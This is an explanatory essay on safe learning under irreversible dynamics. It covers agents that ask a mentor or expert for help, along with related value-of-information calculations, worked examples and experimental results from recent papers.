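A program that learns from a wrong label can usually recover by getting more labels, but a program that acts in the world may not be able to recover from a wrong action. If a delivery robot drives down a staircase to see what happens, it will be too damaged to use what it learns. A mentor can prevent this by showing the robot the right action, or taking it, when asked. But a mentor's mistakes are more dangerous than a labeler's because the action takes effect immediately.

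### Why a learner can't try everything

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It can't safely try either action, because that action may lead to Hell, but it can't ignore an untried action that may lead to Heaven.

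Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a numerical example with two environments. In the first, action a earns 1 per step, while action b moves the agent to a state where every action earns 0 forever. In the second, a and b swap roles. Any agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has at least a 50% chance of starting with the fatal action in one of them. In that environment, it loses on average at least half of the available reward, or about 500 over 1,000 steps and 500,000 over a million. Kosoy calls a state a trap if entering it forces regret to grow in proportion to time.

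Most theories of reinforcement learning rule out traps by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was, or that someone resets it after each attempt. Others judge the agent only by how well it does from its current position. An agent in Hell does perfectly by that standard, because none of its remaining actions is better than any other.

Even that lenient standard leads to reckless behavior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are certain to approach the best performance still open to them in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because one more attempt at any course of action might lead to Heaven. They prove that, unless the real environment does offer near-maximal reward forever, every event eventually happens or becomes impossible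 for the agent to bring about. One such event is the agent's own destruction. (One of the three wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never found out.)

With a mentor, the agent can learn what an action does without being the first to try it. The agent has to decide when to ask, and it should need less help over time.

### Asking while there is something to learn

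Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, keeps one set of probabilities over possible environments and another over possible mentor policies, and updates both by Bayes' rule. At each step, it estimates how much these probabilities would change if the mentor took over for the next step, the next two steps, and so on. The larger the estimated change, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

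Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of asking falls to zero. By then it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, and it would change its behavior if it were earning less. In the long run, it therefore does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation. The proof assumes that the agent's candidates include the real environment and the mentor's real policy, but the mentor can be far from optimal.

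Cohen and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 squares, where some squares dispensed rewards and others were traps that subtracted 30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 6.7% of steps. The mentor was unreliable only about rewards, so the test doesn't show what happens when a mentor is unreliable about danger.

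Mentee's guarantee also has a gap. It leaves exploration to the mentor, but when it acts on its own beliefs, it may wrongly conclude from past experience that a new action is safe. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* closes much of this gap by assuming the worst. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%. Then it chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favorable of those models. To decide whether to ask, it goes through these steps:

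1. Draw one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. Calculate what that mentor would earn in that world.
3. Defer to the mentor if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin.
4. Defer as well if the agent's worst-case value is zero, which means that every option might be disastrous.

Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero. It also has a safety guarantee: if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the one to cause it. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, as long as the agent's class of models is rich enough to detect it.

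The proof imagines a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then pays nothing forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against this model relative to the truth. If the model is among those the agent keeps, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. The probability that the agent ever causes the event is at most

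(1 − β) ÷ (prior probability of the doomsday model)

If that prior is 1 in 1,000, β must be 0.99999 to lower the limit to 1%. At β = 0.99, the formula gives 10, which guarantees nothing. Leaving the mentor in control for a long initial period would help, because evidence would raise the probability of the true model and of its doomsday twin. The agent is also an idealization, since its calculations are intractable unless the class of models is very simple.

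### Asking in unfamiliar states

Neither of these agents can work without a list of possible worlds. Plaut and colleagues replace the list with a measure of how similar two states are. Their agent works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning program, trained on some of the mentor's past answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar state on record in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action.
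3. If even that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. Now and then it also asks in a familiar state, at random, to keep training the program.

The learning program limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how bad each one can be. The check assumes local generalization, which means that if the agent is in state s but takes the action the mentor chose in state s′, the outcome can be worse than with the mentor's action for s by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

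Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that similarity alone isn't enough. Without a further restriction on the mentor's policy, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, and the agent has asked in hardly any of the sections, so it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, but the agent's chance of surviving all million steps is about 4 in a million.

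The restriction that rescues the agent is that the mentor's policy must belong to a known class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. In the 2025 paper, regret and the number of queries are then both of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Regret and queries for T = 1,000,000 | Share of steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
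|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 31,600 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% | 10²² |

The agent soon becomes nearly independent with one dimension, but with ten it may still be asking on half of its steps after a million steps, because it has to collect examples from every region of the space. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples.

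### An adviser who only has to be sane

Kosoy asks less of the mentor in one way and more in another. The adviser, as Kosoy calls the mentor, is "ε-sane" if two conditions hold in every state:

- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, such as entering a trap.
- The adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability of more than ε, which may be small.

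The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. At regular intervals it picks one at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action in that state. If so, it lets the adviser act instead. It learns from everything it observes and drops hypotheses that become too improbable.

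Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not against the adviser. Leaving out constants, an agent that plans about a million steps ahead has regret at most of order 31,600 and delegates at most of order 32 times. The constants matter because both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, that factor is 1,000, which raises the bound on regret above the total the agent could earn.

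The agent can do far better than its adviser. Suppose it faces ten safe levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. An adviser who pulls levers at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated would earn 0.1 per step on average, while Kosoy's agent earns close to 1 per step once it finds the right lever. It needs the adviser only to learn which levers are safe, and it finds the best one by observing the rewards.

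An agent that couldn't observe rewards would need a better adviser. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* compares its setting, in which the agent observes rewards, with an earlier one in which only the adviser does. In the earlier setting, the optimal action had to be the one the adviser was most likely to choose. The agent that relies on similar states never observes rewards either, so it can't tell a mentor's good habits from bad ones.

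The pessimistic agent does observe rewards, and it too can outperform its mentor. In one example, "heads" gives a reward of 1 and "tails" gives 1/2. The mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, so its average reward is 3/4. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

| Agent | When it asks | What the mentor must be like | Guarantee | Effect of the mentor's mistakes |
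|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | More often when it expects to learn more | Follows one of the policies the agent considers possible | Eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and hardly ever asks | It can outgrow wasteful habits but not survive a fatal slip |
| Pessimistic agent | When the mentor might earn more than the agent's own worst case, or that worst case is zero | Follows one of the policies the agent considers possible | The same, and it probably never causes an unprecedented event itself | The mentor may still cause the event |
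| Similarity-based agent (Plaut and colleagues) | When it has no similar state on record, and sometimes at random | Has a fixed policy from a known, learnable class that carries over to similar states | Regret against the mentor and queries both grow more slowly than time | It copies mistakes and extends them to similar states |
| Delegative learner (Kosoy) | When the adviser might never take the planned action | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Regret against the best policy grows more slowly than the planning horizon | Wasteful actions do little harm, but a single unsafe one breaks the guarantee |

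### Matching a mentor who fails

If we score an agent against its mentor, the mentor's mistakes don't count against the agent, but they still do damage. Suppose a mentor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that matches this performance has no regret, but it has a 63% chance of catastrophe within those 1,000 steps.

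Over longer periods, regret becomes meaningless as a score. The 2024 paper defines it as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Over 10,000 steps the mentor's probability is 0.000045, so even an agent that was certain to cause a catastrophe would have a regret of only 0.000045, which looks almost perfect. Plaut and colleagues note that their guarantee becomes trivial in such cases. They think high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists. To have a 99% chance of surviving a million steps, the mentor could make a fatal mistake only about once in 100 million steps.

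An agent can be safer than its mentor if it asks rarely and makes fewer fatal mistakes on its own. Suppose it asks on 67 of 1,000 steps, about the rate that Mentee needed on the grid, and is perfectly safe on the others. With the same mentor, its probability of surviving is 0.999⁶⁷, or 0.94, instead of 0.37. The pessimistic agent's safety guarantee likewise covers the agent's own actions, not the mentor's. But it applies only to events that haven't happened before. If the mentor causes a chemical leak that everyone survives, the guarantee doesn't cover the next leak.

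A mentor's mistakes may also be systematic. In the similarity-based model, the mentor always chooses the same action in the same state. A mentor who takes one bend too fast will do so every time, and the agent may learn to take similar bends too fast.

### Whether anyone is sane enough

Kosoy's first condition requires the adviser's probability of entering a trap to be exactly zero. Even a tiny probability is a problem because the agent's safety check passes any action that the adviser has some chance of taking under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out. Suppose the adviser enters a particular trap once in a billion opportunities, and the agent mistakes the trap for a shortcut. Entering the trap passes the check, so the agent may do it at the first opportunity.

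The theorem covers only advisers who never take an unsafe action, though the proof should extend to those who take one with probability far smaller than ε. An agent that merely imitates its mentor has less of this problem, because it takes each action about as often as the mentor does, but it also can't do much better than the mentor. Aiming for near-optimal performance therefore requires the stronger assumption about the adviser. If the mentor could occasionally slip into the trap but hasn't yet, the pessimistic agent will probably avoid it, because entering it would be unprecedented.

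No surgeon or pilot has a zero probability of fatal error. The condition also has to hold in every state, including strange ones that the agent has got into and the adviser has never seen. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxes it a little by allowing for "corrupt" states, in which neither the adviser nor the reward signal is reliable any longer, perhaps because someone is threatening the adviser or has hacked the reward signal. The adviser has to be sane only outside those states. The post concedes that this is still unrealistic for humans, and that the assumption makes the theory unsuitable for its intended purpose of modeling how AI could help prevent catastrophes, because an adviser who can already avoid every catastrophe doesn't need that help.

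People may come closer to meeting the condition when they act than when they supervise. According to both papers on Bayesian agents, a mentor may never carry out some dangerous series of actions because it is too complicated to do by accident. The same mentor might not recognize the danger while watching the agent begin that series. So asking a mentor "What would you do here?" can be safer than asking the same mentor "May I do this?"

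But a sane adviser isn't enough in every environment. For example, there could be two worlds, each with three actions: a, b and "commit". The agent gets no reward until it commits, and then gets rewards for only as many steps as it took before committing. The reward per step is the fraction of those earlier actions that were a in the first world, and the fraction that were b in the second. The adviser knows when to commit, but until then it chooses a or b at random with equal probability. Each wrong choice loses only about one step's reward, and half of the choices are right, so the adviser is sane in spirit.

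If the right time to commit is after 1,000 steps, the best policy earns 1,000 and the adviser earns about 500. The agent can't reliably beat the adviser, because the adviser behaves identically in both worlds and no reward arrives until it is too late to change anything. If the agent always chose a, it would earn 1,000 in one world and nothing in the other. Kosoy's theorem avoids this problem by covering only environments with a fixed, finite number of states. Here, as in much of life, the outcome depends on the whole history of choices.

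The similarity-based agent avoids the sanity condition, but it must reliably recognize when a state is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a major open problem. If the agent wrongly judges a new state to be familiar, it doesn't ask, and the mentor gets no chance to prevent the mistake.

### Experiments with mentors who are often wrong

Recent experiments pair learners with mentors who often make mistakes. Most of these experiments use simulations where the learner can start again, so they measure slow or failed learning more than lasting loss.

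The harm from a wrong answer depends on which wrong action the mentor chooses. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), an inaccurate teacher recommends the action it considers worst rather than a random one. The difference is large when there are traps. Suppose a mentor errs on 1% of queries, and one of the four available actions is a trap. If the mentor picks randomly among the four when it errs, the learner has a 0.78 probability of surviving 100 queries. If it always picks the trap when it errs, the probability drops to 0.37.

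Following a weak mentor everywhere can be worse than having no mentor. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a learner advised by a language model on two tasks. A learner that asked at nearly every state scored 0.056 on the first task and 0.054 on the second, while one that never asked scored 0.093 and 0.124. The adviser's mistakes kept overriding a policy that was improving by itself. The paper adds a gate that lets the learner act on advice only when it seems worth following. The gate held back deliberately corrupted replies. When the researchers disabled this check, the learner carried out all of them. But the method's average advantage across the two tasks was not statistically significant, so the gate seems better at preventing harm than at helping the learner benefit from a poor adviser.

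Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared several ways of using an expert controller, and deliberately made the expert worse by tuning it badly, biasing its actions or adding noise to what it observed. No method was best throughout, and each failed under different conditions. One did worse than learning without an expert when the expert was about as good as the learner could have become alone. Methods that learn a correction to the expert's action could not correct it enough when the expert was far from optimal. Methods that start the learner off with examples from the expert collapsed when the expert was badly tuned, because those examples contaminated the learner's memory.

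Learners have some protection from a mentor's mistakes if they judge the mentor's actions by their results. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores the expert's driving with the same reward as the learner's own. Some earlier methods gave the expert's actions an artificially high reward, which in effect assumes that the expert is always right. When the learner is uncertain, the expert takes over for a short run of steps, long enough to show a complete maneuver. The learner then has to drive unaided for a while. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) also trains its learner on rewards from the environment. Its teacher is a costly and sometimes mistaken AI model, and the goal is a policy that no longer needs the teacher. The teacher still has to be competent enough to provide a useful signal.

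A mentor called only in emergencies can fail in a more harmful way. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a separate recovery controller takes over when a simulated robot gets into trouble. It completed 97% to 100% of its rescues on two of the robots, but only 70% to 91% on a third, called Ant. Two existing methods that rely on rescue failed on Ant, as did ordinary learning, and the robots fell between 38,000 and 55,000 times. According to the paper, a learner that waits for rescue keeps returning to unsafe states and never learns to avoid them. SafeExplorer, which also trains the learner to manage without rescue, reached the target performance in all ten runs with about a tenth as many falls or fewer, though even 3,800 falls would be far too many for a real robot.

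Some learners can benefit from a hostile expert. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), experts compare pieces of the learner's behavior and report which is better, and the learner estimates how much to trust each expert. Its trust in an expert who answered at random stayed near zero. Its trust in an expert who was always wrong became negative, so it reversed that expert's answers. With one such adversary among four experts, the learner succeeded about 85% of the time on a robot-arm task. The best competing method succeeded about half as often, and two others almost never did. Reversal works here because the learner receives a judgment and can reinterpret it before acting. If a hostile mentor chooses the action directly, the learner finds out that the action was bad only after the robot has taken it.

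## Choosing between asking, exploring and hedging

The car buyer can pay the mechanic, try the car out, or buy something safer. To compare these options, she works out the expected payoff of the decision she will make after each one and subtracts any expense or possible loss from the option itself. If she will use what she learns in later decisions, she counts the payoffs of those decisions too.

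*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) applies the same calculation to programs that spend time computing before they return an answer. A short-sighted version values each step as if the program had to answer immediately afterwards, while the full version also counts the value of later steps that the current one makes possible. The short-sighted version would undervalue the buyer's second opinion, which was worth little except as a step towards a third.

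### A single purchase

Suppose the seller lets the buyer keep the car for a month before she decides. Any fault will show up by then, so the trial is as informative as a perfect answer, which is worth 6. If the trial's expected cost is k, its net value is 6 − k. Asking a mechanic who has an accuracy of 0.8 and charges 1 has a net value of 2.2, so asking is better when k is more than 3.8.

If the trial is free when the car is good but she pays for the breakdown when it is bad, k is 0.4 times the cost of the breakdown. Asking is then better than the trial when a breakdown costs more than 9.5. She can also do both, asking the mechanic first and taking the car for a month only if he passes it.

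| Cost of a breakdown | Trial only | Mechanic only | Mechanic, then a trial if he says "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 9.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Doing both is best when a breakdown costs between about 7 and 20, because the mechanic screens out most of the cars that would break down. If the month's cost doesn't depend on the car's condition, as with a rental fee, doing both is never best.

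The buyer can hedge by going to a dealer who charges more for a similar car but takes it back if it is faulty. Suppose this pays +4 if the car is good and −3 if it is bad. Her expected payoff without advice then rises from 0 to 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the mechanic's advice has value only if it raises her expected payoff above 1.2.

| | Without the dealer | With the dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff without advice | 0 | 1.2 |
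| Value of a perfect answer | 6 | 4.8 |
| Value of an answer with accuracy 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Break-even accuracy, free advice | 0.571 | 0.654 |
| Break-even accuracy, fee of 1 | 0.643 | 0.729 |

A mechanic with an accuracy of 0.7 who charges 1 leaves her with 0.8. That is better than staying home, but worse than going to the dealer without asking anyone.

A hedge can also make advice more valuable. Suppose the dealer's terms are worse, at +4 and −7. At a probability of 0.6, she would turn them down because she would lose 0.4 on average. If the mechanic with an accuracy of 0.55 then says "good", the probability rises to about 0.65 and the dealer's car becomes worth buying, though the cheaper one still isn't. His answer, which was worthless before, is now worth 0.06.

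The fee at which asking stops being worthwhile depends on the problem. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) tested a learner that could commit to an action or wait for one more label. Across a grid of designed cases, waiting was best in 19.6% when the label was free, in 9.1% when the fee was 0.1, and in none when the fee was 1.

### When the same answer is useful again

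Suppose the buyer runs a taxi firm and wants several cars from one production batch, which are either all good or all bad. If she has to buy them all at once, the mechanic's verdict on the batch is worth 3.2 per car. If she can buy them one at a time, and any fault would show up before she buys the next car, she can use the first car to test the batch.

| Cars she wants | Value of the mechanic's answer if she buys all at once | Value if she buys one at a time |
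|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 19.2 | 0 |

With six cars to buy, she should buy the first one even if the mechanic says "bad", because a 3 in 11 chance of gaining 60 from a good batch outweighs an 8 in 11 chance of losing 20 on a single bad car. Since she would buy it whatever he says, she has no reason to ask. So having many future uses makes advice more valuable if she has to commit to them all together, but can make it worthless if she can stop after a bad start.

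This depends on her being able to afford the first mistake. If a bad car cost her 80 instead of 20, the mechanic's answer would still have some value if she wanted fewer than 22 cars. If one bad car could bankrupt the firm, the first purchase could be a trap like those in the mentor problems, and she should not treat it as a trial.

Health economists count the future uses of information by the number of patients it will affect. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes the usual method, which is to estimate how many people the treatment decision will affect before new treatments or prices make it obsolete. Analysts have used periods of 5 to 15 years. A Dutch study, *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure*, used five years and about 285,000 eligible patients, and discounted later benefits by 4% a year. If the discounting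 starts in the second year, information worth one euro per patient is worth about €263,000 in total.

### Learning from one's own results or from an expert's

In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) study a learner playing a bandit, a problem in which it repeatedly picks one of several actions whose average payoffs it doesn't know. An expert who does know them plays the same bandit alongside it. At each step, the learner must choose whether to update its beliefs using its own action and outcome or using the expert's outcome. It can't see which action the expert took.

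Both sources are free, and the learner keeps its own payoff whichever it uses, so the choice depends only on information. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It calculates how likely each action is to be the best one, given its current beliefs about which world it is in.
2. It estimates how much its own next result would reduce its uncertainty about the best action, averaged over the actions it might take and the outcomes it might see.
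3. It makes the same estimate for the expert's next outcome.
4. It learns from whichever source has the larger expected reduction.

The quantity in steps 2 and 3 is the mutual information between the best action A* and the observation D:

I(A*; D) = H(A*) − H(A* | D)

H(A*) is the entropy of the learner's current beliefs about the best action, and H(A* | D) is their expected entropy after the observation.

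For example, take two levers and two equally likely worlds. In the first world, lever A wins 80% of the time and lever B 30%. In the second, these rates are swapped. The expert always pulls the better lever and so wins 80% of the time in both worlds, so seeing whether the expert wins tells the learner nothing about which lever is better. The learner's own pull gives 0.19 bits. Now suppose that A wins 90% of the time in the first world, B wins 60% of the time in the second, and the worse lever wins half the time in both. The expert now wins 90% of the time in the first world and 60% in the second. The expert's outcome gives 0.09 bits and the learner's own pull 0.08 on average, so the learner should watch the expert.

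The learner can also study the expert's past outcomes before it starts. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this lowers the upper limit on the learner's expected regret. The limit is proportional to the square root of the learner's remaining uncertainty about the best action, so it halves if the outcomes remove three-quarters of that uncertainty.

They tested both uses of the expert on simulated bandits with 50 actions and 500 candidate worlds, one of which was real. The payoff was the outcome itself, which ranged from −50 to 50.

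| Test | The best action's outcomes | Studying the expert's outcomes first | Choosing a source at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Follow the same distribution in every world | No benefit | The learner consistently chose its own results |
| Asymmetric | Follow slightly different distributions in different worlds | Almost no regret from the start after 2,000 outcomes | At step 2,000, regret was 12% and 8% lower than for learners with a single source |
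| Strongly asymmetric | Are always 2 in the real world | No regret after five outcomes | After 500 steps, regret was 99% lower than for a learner using only its own results |

In the symmetric test, a learner that watched only the expert never learned anything, although the expert was perfect.

The 99% gain comes from a test in which the expert's outcomes identified the real world almost as well as a label would. In most of the other worlds, the chance of getting exactly 2 was around 1 in 100. Each time the learner saw the expert get a 2, the odds in favor of the real world rose by a factor of roughly 100, so two or three observations were enough to pick it out of 500. The 12% and 8% gains are a better guide to ordinary problems, but even there the learner had a complete list of possible worlds and could watch without penalty. It had to choose only because it couldn't learn from both observations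 at every step.

### When the learner trusts the wrong expert

In these tests the learner correctly assumed that the expert always took the best action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave it the outcomes of two worse experts to learn from in advance, without indicating that anything had changed.

The mistaken expert sometimes took the best action and otherwise chose one of the others at random. At worst, its outcomes did not help the learner. As the expert became more reliable, the learner's average regret fell towards zero, but much more slowly than with a perfect expert.

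The adversarial expert mixed genuine outcomes with false ones. The false outcomes would be typical of the best action in a different world, and were chosen to steer the learner towards a bad action. When few of the outcomes were genuine, the learner did worse than it would have with no expert data at all. The learner settles on the world whose best action would produce outcomes most like the ones it has seen. If the false outcomes make the wrong world the closest match, more data makes the learner more confident in that world.

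The remedy is to learn how the expert behaves at the same time as learning about the world. The learner keeps a large set of paired guesses, each consisting of a possible world and a possible policy for the expert, with a weight for how plausible the pair is. When it sees an expert outcome y, it multiplies each pair's weight by

Σₐ π(a) P(y | a, world)

where π(a) is how often the expert takes action a according to that pair. The sum is the probability of the outcome if both guesses are right. The learner then compares the two sources as before, but with its doubts about the expert included.

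Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested this with 20 actions and an expert who took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. In the symmetric bandit, where the expert's outcomes were useless anyway, the random actions made little difference. In the strongly asymmetric bandit, a learner that assumed the expert was perfect had high regret throughout, while one that modeled the expert switched to relying on its own results.

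This protects the learner well, but the learner seems to have thrown away useful evidence. About half of the expert's outcomes would still have been exactly 2, which is very unlikely in most of the other worlds. A learner that knew the expert was right half the time could have identified the real world from a few observations. The method also assumes that the expert can't invent outcomes and that its policy never changes, so it would not stop an expert that is honest at first and lies later.

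### More information is not always worth more

Choosing the more informative source is reasonable when both are free to consult and all mistakes are about equally bad. But in general, the more informative question can be worth far less. Tuisov proves this with an example similar to the following. A program has to guess two facts. The first is a coin toss, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 1. The second is "no" nine times in ten, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 100. Learning the first fact provides 1 bit of information and is worth 0.5, while learning the second provides only 0.47 bits but is worth 10. With other numbers, the ratio between the two values can be arbitrarily large.

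In the other direction, Tuisov proves that very little information can't be worth much. The value of an answer is at most

largest possible loss × √(I ÷ 2)

where I is the information in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The car buyer can lose at most 20 compared with the right choice, and the mechanic with an accuracy of 0.55 supplies about 0.005 nats. His answer is therefore worth less than 1 in any such decision, and she can refuse a fee of 1 without working out what she would do after each reply.

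These results apply to steps that matter only because they affect the final decision, so they don't cover buying the first taxi, which has a payoff of its own.

### When only the expert can teach

In the taxi example, the buyer learned from whatever she bought. Jarrett and colleagues study a program that oversees a junior doctor's diagnoses and finds out whether a diagnosis was right only when it consults a senior doctor. The usual bandit exploration methods work badly here. Trying a different action at random usually gives the program no feedback, and optimistic methods, which favor actions that might turn out well, lead it to ask less often.

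A simple rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected immediate penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.4 for calling the senior doctor, and the program estimates a 0.7 probability that the junior doctor is right. Accepting the junior doctor's diagnosis has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the program accepts it. But if the 0.7 estimate is too high, the program will keep accepting similar diagnoses without learning that the estimate is wrong.

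Jarrett and colleagues' method, UMPIRE, reduces the penalty for asking according to how much the answer should improve later decisions. If the reduction in this example is 50%, the penalty falls to 0.2 and the program calls the senior doctor. The reduction is large at first and shrinks to zero as the program runs out of things to learn. Unlike the bandit learner's rule, UMPIRE converts information into an expected decrease in mistakes before comparing it with a penalty, although the conversion gives only an upper limit.

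UMPIRE had lower regret than the alternatives on all six datasets. The experiments also compared it with a program that asked equally often but at random times, to check that UMPIRE didn't do better just by asking more often. On 2,000 cases of possible Alzheimer's disease, UMPIRE wrongly accepted the simulated junior's diagnosis 90 times and the other program 128 times.

UMPIRE's lead shrank when the expert's answers were noisier, because the program was less able to distinguish its own ignorance from the expert's randomness. The lead also shrank as the penalty for asking fell, since a program that can ask with almost no penalty has little need to be selective about when it asks.

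The noise test gives limited evidence about wrong answers because it treats the senior doctor's diagnosis as correct by definition and charges the program only the fee for it. Noise therefore makes the expert harder to predict, but the test leaves out any harm to patients from the expert's own errors.

### Deciding when to ask, and whom

In an intermediate case, the learner sees what it gets but not how good it is. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a bandit problem in which a program recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. After each recommendation, the program sees what type of paper the student found, but not how relevant that paper was. On any turn, it can instead ask one of three professors which of two types of paper is more relevant.

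The professors' mistakes can be useful because they are more frequent when the two types are close in relevance, so their frequency is evidence of the size of the gap. Suppose benchmark papers have a relevance of 5, and application papers have a relevance of either 8 or 6. The best conference depends on which figure is right, but a professor who never errs prefers application papers in both cases. One who errs more on close calls might prefer them 82% of the time if their relevance is 8 and 62% of the time if it is 6. After enough answers, the program can tell the two cases apart.

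Freedman and colleagues' program plans several steps ahead and mixes recommendations with questions. Over 1,000 steps on 20 problems, it earned more on average than programs that asked and recommended at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. It also did better when it could choose whom to ask than when it was assigned someone at random.

The comparison with fixed schedules probably exaggerates the benefit of good timing. The fixed-schedule programs could ask only the middle professor, whose answers were right about 52% of the time even for types 7 points apart, so some of the gap must come from having a better teacher.

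They also applied the method to a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines, in which infection tests of varying price and accuracy took the place of the professors. A program that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher on average during the trial, probably because it saved the cost of the tests. But it never identified the best vaccine. If doctors will later vaccinate people outside the trial, a score that covers only the trial leaves out most of the value of the tests.

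### Buying an opinion on an ambiguous option

Sometimes an agent can't assign probabilities to how noisy its own experience will be. In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, Pourbabaee (2021) models an agent that divides its time between a safe option with a known return and a new one whose return is either high or low. The new option produces a continuous stream of noisy results, and the agent isn't sure how the noise is distributed. It dislikes this ambiguity, so it plans for an unfavorable distribution, which has the same effect as deducting a fixed amount for using the new option.

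The agent uses the new option only while its probability p of a high return is above a cut-off:

cut-off = (λ − 1)η ÷ (λ − η)

Here η is the probability at which the new option would be worth choosing for its immediate return alone, after subtracting the penalty for ambiguity. λ is above 1 and gets closer to 1 as the agent's own results become more informative or as the agent becomes more patient. The cut-off is always below η because trying the new option also teaches the agent something.

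Now an expert starts sending a continuous report on the new option, noisy but with a known distribution. The agent can learn from this report even while using the safe option. Pourbabaee proves that the expert never lowers the cut-off for trying the new option. The agent has less reason to accept bad results in order to learn when it can wait for a favourable report from the expert.

The cut-offs below are for one of the paper's sets of figures, where the safe return is 0.2 and the new one is 0 or 1.

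| Situation | Probability needed to use the new option |
|---|---|
| The agent considers only the immediate return | 0.71 |
| It learns from its own results | 0.32 |
| It also has an expert whose reports are about as noisy as in the paper's example (γ = 0.3) | 0.64 |
| It also has a much noisier expert (γ = 1) | 0.47 |

The service is worth most to the agent at a probability of about 0.48, where it is equivalent to an extra return of 0.07 per unit of time, more than a third of the safe return. It is worth only about 0.015 at 0.1, because good news is unlikely, and about 0.02 at 0.9, because the agent is already nearly sure. So the best time to hire the expert is when the agent would otherwise be trying the new option without much confidence in it.

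In this model, the expert reports for as long as the agent likes, and the noise in the reports is unbiased. An expert with an unknown bias would bring back the ambiguity that the agent consulted the expert to avoid.

### The order in which to check

The agent can start with the checks that need only its own payoffs, since estimating an expert's accuracy may take dozens of test questions.

1. Check the stakes. Find the best expected payoff available now, including any hedge, and subtract it from the expected payoff with a perfect answer. With the dealer available, the car buyer gets 6 − 1.2 = 4.8. If this is less than the cheapest fee or trial and the decision won't come up again, act or hedge without asking.
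2. Check whether a bad result can be undone. If exploring could lead into a trap, rule it out, however good its average payoff looks. Otherwise, work out its expected cost. A breakdown that costs 15 gives the month's trial an expected cost of 6, which uses up everything the buyer could gain from it.
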